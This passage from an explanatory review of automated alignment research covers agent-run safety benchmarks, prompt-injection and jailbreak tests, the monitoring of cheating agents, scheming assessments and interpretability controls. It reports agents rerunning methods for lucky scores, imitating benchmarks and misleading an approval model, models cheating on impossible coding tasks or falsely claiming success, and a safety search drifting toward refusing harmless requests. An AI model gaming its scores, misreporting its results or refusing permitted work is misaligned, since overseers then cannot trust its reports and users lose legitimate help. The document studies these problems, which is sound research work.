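| Wen and colleagues | A different vague direction for each agent | No directions | 1 | Much faster and higher |
| Wen and colleagues, in development | Specific ideas written in advance by Claude | Vague directions | Not stated | Much worse |
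| Chen and colleagues | One specific human idea for the whole team | Agents' own choice | 30 | About equal |
| Chen and colleagues | A different human idea for each agent | Agents' own choice | 7 | No better |

Differences in diversity among the agents explain much of the apparent conflict. Wen and colleagues' directions spread the agents out. In Chen and colleagues' main test, all five agents in a team started from the same idea, so that idea could not have spread them out. But the teams with five different ideas started out more varied and still gained nothing, so initial diversity is not enough to produce a gain.

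Specificity may explain why the variety did not last. An agent told to reweight the training data can try one method after another and still be following its direction, but an agent that starts from one detailed method can only switch to whichever method is scoring best when its own falls behind. The poor results from Claude's pool of specific ideas fit this explanation, although they come from informal development runs.

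Another difference is that all of Chen and colleagues' agents began with a survey covering several kinds of method, while Wen and colleagues describe no such survey. Reading the survey may have given the undirected agents much of what the vague directions supplied in Wen and colleagues' earlier study, but it did not keep them diverse.

Convergence may also do less harm on some problems than on others. Researchers have already published effective treatments for failures such as sycophancy, so agents that all refine the leading treatment can do well. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly agents explored and how well they did. In weak-to-strong supervision, the published methods had reached only 0.23, so a team that settled on familiar ideas could miss larger gains.

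The newer model may choose better directions on its own. Neither study ran both models on the same problem, so nobody can tell how much this mattered. Chance may also have contributed, since Wen and colleagues had only one team of each kind.

Specificity has the most support of these explanations because it fits results from both studies. Testing it would require giving several teams each combination of vague or specific directions and shared or distinct directions, with the same model and problem throughout. Repeating the experiment without the survey would show whether directions matter more when agents have read less.

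### How far the benchmark gains carried

An agent that improves a benchmark score may have fixed the underlying failure or only learned what that benchmark measures. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model is processing. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks that the team had not used, it closed the gap by 2% on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

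In a repeat of the test on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents each used a different benchmark and together proposed 1,188 methods. All three teams improved the score on their own benchmark, but their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on the others. Most of these discoveries were therefore false positives as ways to make a model resist jailbreaks, even though they did raise one benchmark's score.

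The main runs used several benchmarks at once and did much better. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods also kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large and did better than no training in almost all the Petri audits. The audits are stronger evidence than the unseen benchmark, because Chen and colleagues used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods but did not use the audit results to select any method.

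For two failures, they also audited methods lower on the leaderboard. The table gives Petri scores from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| | Untrained model | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. The large gap between the middle and the top corresponded to a gain of 0.4 points on prompt injection and no detectable gain on deception. An imperfect proxy would produce this pattern, but Chen and colleagues point out that the small models may also have reached the limit of how safely they can behave. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

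The check on general abilities was fairly loose. The winning methods lowered the model's instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed. But if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 attempts, so some of the decline is probably real.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a model close to production. Over about 60 hours, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is more promising than that of the earlier production trial, but here the agents were optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri could no longer serve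 as an independent test.

### Lucky scores and exploits

The winner of each main run was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so its score is probably somewhat too high even if every agent behaved honestly. Some agents also tried to inflate their scores. A monitoring model read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, tried to mislead the model that approved proposals, or did both.

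Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it repeated a method that already worked well. None became a reported result. The 2.4% figure is not a false-positive rate, however, because it leaves out honest methods that scored well by luck and any cheating the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

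Wen and colleagues found several kinds of exploits, none of which they had predicted. Some methods used regularities in the test data that had nothing to do with the weak model's supervision. Others obtained information about the correct answers from the scoring process, or selected the luckiest of many training runs and built on it. Wen and colleagues disqualified the entries they caught, but new exploits appeared after they fixed the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours of work.

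A harder test set did not always expose methods that exploited patterns in the data. On mathematics and code, these methods also did well on test questions chosen to differ from the training data, because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing discoveries on entirely new datasets, as they did with the methods from the chat task.

Chen and colleagues report the clearest case of a search drifting toward degenerate solutions, and it involved no deception. They had 12 agents spend a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The submission with the highest safety score, 48 points, failed a check because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission to pass every check scored 22, and every submission that scored between the two failed the same check. A search guided by the safety score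 alone would have chosen a model that appeared safer at least partly because it refused more harmless requests.

Chen and colleagues added the check before the run because they knew that the easiest way for a model to look safe is to refuse more requests. This knowledge kept the search from rewarding a bad training method, though it did not lead the agents to a better one.

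## Alignment questions without a dependable test

The check on refusals worked because researchers can count how often a model turns down harmless requests, but they have no similar way to measure how often a future model would deceive people once it was powerful enough to get away with it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-generated research on such questions could persuade everyone involved and still be badly wrong, even if the agents were not trying to sabotage it.

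### How a safety assessment becomes overconfident

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps align the next. Before developers deploy a new agent, the research must produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

Their argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks made by Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success that fuzzy tasks lack. People still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. The danger is in fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a more capable one. Even running an automated safety test involves fuzzy choices about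 which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them.

People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an agent's mistakes to be harder to find, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose 100 reports contain ten obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and ten subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch ten errors and miss ten. If training then eliminates nine obvious errors and one subtle one, reviewers will on average catch 1.8 of the remaining ten and miss 8.2. Judging progress by the 82% fall in errors caught would greatly overestimate it, since the number missed has fallen by only 18%.

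Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce more research than people have time to read, and some of their arguments may become too hard to follow. If agents start to design their own alignment metrics, a flawed metric will affect all later work that optimises it.

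This argument is mostly about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and they do not measure whether reviewers miss more errors in an agent's research than in a person's.

### What ten checks are worth

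Suppose ten checkers each wrongly accept 10% of false claims. The number of false claims that get past all ten depends on how often the checkers make the same mistakes.

| Checkers' errors | False claims that all ten accept |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 billion |
| Independent except for a shared blind spot covering 1% of false claims | About 1 in 100 |
| Identical | 1 in 10 |

In the middle row, each checker still accepts 10% of false claims overall, and the correlation between any two checkers is only about 0.09, which someone comparing a few dozen of their verdicts would probably not notice. Even so, the ten checkers together are no better than two fully independent ones.

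Training an agent to get its claims accepted makes this worse, because the agent will tend to produce more false claims that pass. The 1% applies only to ordinary false claims. If half of the agent's false claims fell in the blind spot, half would get past all ten checkers.

The same problem arises when people combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next agent is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how language models behave. Suppose the chance of scheming is 20% beforehand, a harmless agent always passes each paper's test, and a scheming one passes a third of the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 236,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a scheming agent would then pass every test, ten passes only reduce it to about 1 in 41. The combined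 assessment can therefore be thousands of times too optimistic even if no individual paper contains a mistake.

Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarises an account by Yue Shen, whose team used separate AI agents to do and review work for a protein-design competition. The reviewing agent helped, but it missed some errors because it shared the other agents' assumptions. Human experts trained in the same tradition also share assumptions, so replacing the agents with people would not guarantee an independent review.

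Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for tasks that people judge badly. Developers could train them on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill transfers, but confirming the transfer would require a way to check the harder task. Developers could also break a hard judgement into easier parts, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. Existing schemes for doing this assume that the parts are easy to recombine. In a safety assessment the parts are probabilities with correlated errors, and nobody has a satisfactory method for combining them.

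### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Interpretability research looks for evidence inside a neural network rather than in its behaviour, but it also has a problem with false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

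A network with random weights has learned nothing, which makes it the AI equivalent of a dead salmon. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such networks to check a popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A language model describes each feature from examples of text that activate it, and the description scores well if a language model can use it to recognise where the feature is active.

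When Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones in many settings. But scores fell to roughly chance when the team fed a trained network random noise in place of its representations of words, so the scoring method did not give high scores to everything.

The likely explanation is that many features of a random network respond to a single word or part of a word. A description such as "the word *river*" is then accurate, but it does not describe anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not evidence that a feature reflects learned computation. They do not dismiss the features found in trained networks, because those in later layers responded to a wider range of words. The scores did separate trained from random networks better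 in the smallest models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values, without changing the network being studied. The resulting features scored nearly as well as those of fully trained autoencoders. One partly random autoencoder accounted for 79% of the variation in the network's activity, compared with 85% for the fully trained version.

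### What each control rules out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general test. A researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B randomised versions of it, then counts how many of the randomised versions score at least as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a finding passes at the 5% level only if it beats all 20.

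The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activity. Probes trained on any layer of the language model BERT could classify film reviews as positive or not much more accurately than guessing. But no layer gave significantly better results than the randomised networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers gave significantly better results than the randomised networks.

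A third experiment tried to predict the locations of named places from a network's internal values. It kept the trained word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word when it enters the network, and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. By the last layer, the randomised networks had lost some of this information, while the trained network did clearly better. The trained layers had therefore added some information to the embeddings, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

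Other controls apply to circuits, which are small sets of connections that supposedly produce a particular behaviour. Each control rules out a different explanation for a good score.

| Control | Explanation excluded if the finding beats it |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | A chance pattern in the data |
| Fully random weights | The network's architecture and the input text are enough |
| Random layers above trained embeddings | The information was already in the embeddings |
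| Random circuit of the same size | Any circuit with that many connections would do |

None of these controls can show that an explanation is the only one that fits. Suppose a network has two parts, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either part is 1. One researcher switches B off, sees that the output is still correct, and concludes that A produces it. Another switches A off and concludes the same about B. Each has found a real property of the trained network, and preferring the simplest explanation does not help because the two are equally simple.

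An experiment can settle this case. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the account that relies on B alone predicts 0. Thinking of this experiment requires some idea of the network's structure, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the rival accounts. Theory would help by suggesting a better test.

Later studies of circuits support both the concern and the view that the methods find something. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which covered one task in one model, found that circuits changed a good deal when researchers varied reasonable choices in the analysis, though less than random circuits of the same size (0.27 against 0.42 on its measure of instability). *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits that had the same size and came from the same automated method. In 13% to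 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the worse circuit got the better score on the usual measure, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's output.

A dependable test matters more once agents do the searching. *MechRL* (2026) trains agents to find circuits and treats a high score as possible reward hacking until the circuit passes three checks. Removing the circuit must destroy the behaviour, a random circuit of the same size must fail, and the circuit must contain the components that human researchers had already identified. The last check uses prior knowledge to catch false positives, but it works only for behaviours that people have already explained.

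### Good engineering, weak tests

Interpretability at least produces scores that researchers can compare with a control, but much research starts from a question that has no score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the character of the data given to a model for tabular data.

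Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were disappointing, so better hypotheses would mostly have been wasted. In the project on tables, the agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never returned to them, although it had 110 hours left. If a test detects a real effect only 30% of the time, a researcher who abandons each idea after one failure discards 70% of the good ones.

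That agent then concluded that no method of the kind it had tried could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers had repeatedly rejected the drafts and raised many of the same criticisms as the experts, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats. Because both papers were poor, the study cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

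Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. However, a repeat of the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults, and newer models have not removed the difficulty. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave each of nine agents 15 open research problems, and none of the 135 submissions met the standard set by a scientist in the field. The standard was strict, and 128 submissions lacked adequate files or records. But 104 also had inadequate analysis or explanation, which better record-keeping would not fix.

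### A community of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint from November 2026, reports a much larger experiment. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and their colleagues let 936 agents from 35 laboratories work for 12 weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Maier (2026) describes the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

The agents were much better at checking numbers than at judging a paper from its text. Their audits recomputed headline findings from saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. Referees that read only the text objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. None of the 21 text-only judging set-ups passed a simple control check that used text with its words scrambled.

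Testing the referees' criticisms with code made them far more useful. When an agent turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the original data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. But code can't settle what a result means. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect, much like the agent Nguyen criticised. Maier adds that many agents ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots.

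Reviewers that read only text can also accept papers about experiments that were never run. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents wrote such papers and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them.

The evidence that the 936 agents lacked new ideas is weaker than it looks. Maier reports that 20% of the agents' core studies on continual learning (how a model learns new tasks without forgetting old ones) introduced a new concept, method or benchmark, compared with 90% of human papers. But the human papers were all accepted by leading conferences, which select for novelty. In a blinded comparison with ordinary human preprints, the agents' novelty scores were only 0.39 points lower on a ten-point scale. However, those scores came from two language models that read only the text, and the study gives reasons to distrust such judges.

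### Does theory have to come first?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether agents can make progress before people have a better theory. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has argued that people who do not understand a problem cannot hand it over to an AI, because they cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good. By this argument, even if agents proposed excellent ideas, people would need theory to recognise them.

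Leike is more optimistic about starting with what researchers can measure. In his plan, AI systems help align slightly more capable successors, so they don't have to solve the whole problem at once. People check the work with AI assistance, which is usually easier than producing it. A model can then draw plenty of ideas from its training, and researchers can select among them using measurements and human review. The experiments on weak-to-strong supervision fit this plan well because each idea received a score. The 936 agents fit it only in part because they could reliably check code against claims but not what the results implied.

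Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separates empirical alignment research, which experiments can check, from conceptual research, which relies more on judgement. He hopes that automating empirical research will make it safer to automate conceptual research. For example, automated experiments could show how training on one kind of task affects behaviour on another. A theory of these effects would let people predict an agent's performance on tasks they cannot grade.

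Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, draws a similar line but puts the design of metrics and benchmarks on the conceptual side. Empirical researchers do that work today, and he notes that it is often the hardest part of an experiment. He expects AI companies to automate the rest of empirical research anyway, because it needs the same skills as research on making models more capable. People who want to help should therefore work on specifying what the agents ought to measure. (His third type, direct alignment work, covers the engineering of particular systems, such as auditing their training data.)

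Wentworth and Cotton-Barratt both want knowledge mainly to improve tests, and some evidence suggests it helps more with testing than with proposing ideas. In the experiment on ten alignment failures, starting from a researcher's idea brought no measurable gain. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead gave an agent human guidance on how to build a test. The agent had to create benchmarks for other research agents that strong models would find difficult for legitimate reasons. Claude Opus 5, which had not helped build the benchmarks, then attempted the best version of each.

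| Human guidance | Score on a benchmark about replies to peer review | Score on a benchmark about avoiding dead-end ideas |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence of intent | 83 | 91 |
| Detailed specification and selected sources | 66 | 84 |

With no guidance, the agent chose its own subject and built a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98, leaving almost no room to measure improvement. An agent can also get low scores by setting impossible tasks, so Li and colleagues required a reference solution that passed and approval from five AI judges. They report that benchmarks built without human guidance failed these checks more often.

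This is early evidence from very few runs. The detailed guidance came with a set of sources, so the specification may not account for all of the improvement. The model that built the benchmarks also acted as all five judges, so the benchmarks and judgments could share the same errors, a problem that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

Theory can also introduce shared errors. If a mistaken theory guides the proposals, the tests and the interpretation of the results, all three will be wrong together. Examples include the A-Lab's failure to rule out known disordered crystals and the simulated scientists' illusion of success. Bowkis and colleagues point to the luminiferous ether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists eventually abandoned it because experiments could contradict it, and the safety of a powerful machine had not depended on it in the meantime.

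This objection does not refute Wentworth's argument, because working without a theory does not make anyone better at recognising a good answer. But the objection is a reason not to rely on a single theory. Half of the ten papers on scheming could have assumed a second theory that also had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the first. The chance of scheming after ten passes would then have fallen from about 1 in 41 to roughly 1 in 370.

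Researchers can also measure how often checkers fail together. Bowkis and colleagues suggest hiding errors in research papers and seeing which errors reviewers catch, or testing agents on finished research whose results they have not seen. If none of 300 planted errors got past all ten checkers, the share of such errors that all ten miss would probably be below 1%. That estimate would not cover errors nobody thought to plant, including any that follow from a theory everyone accepts.
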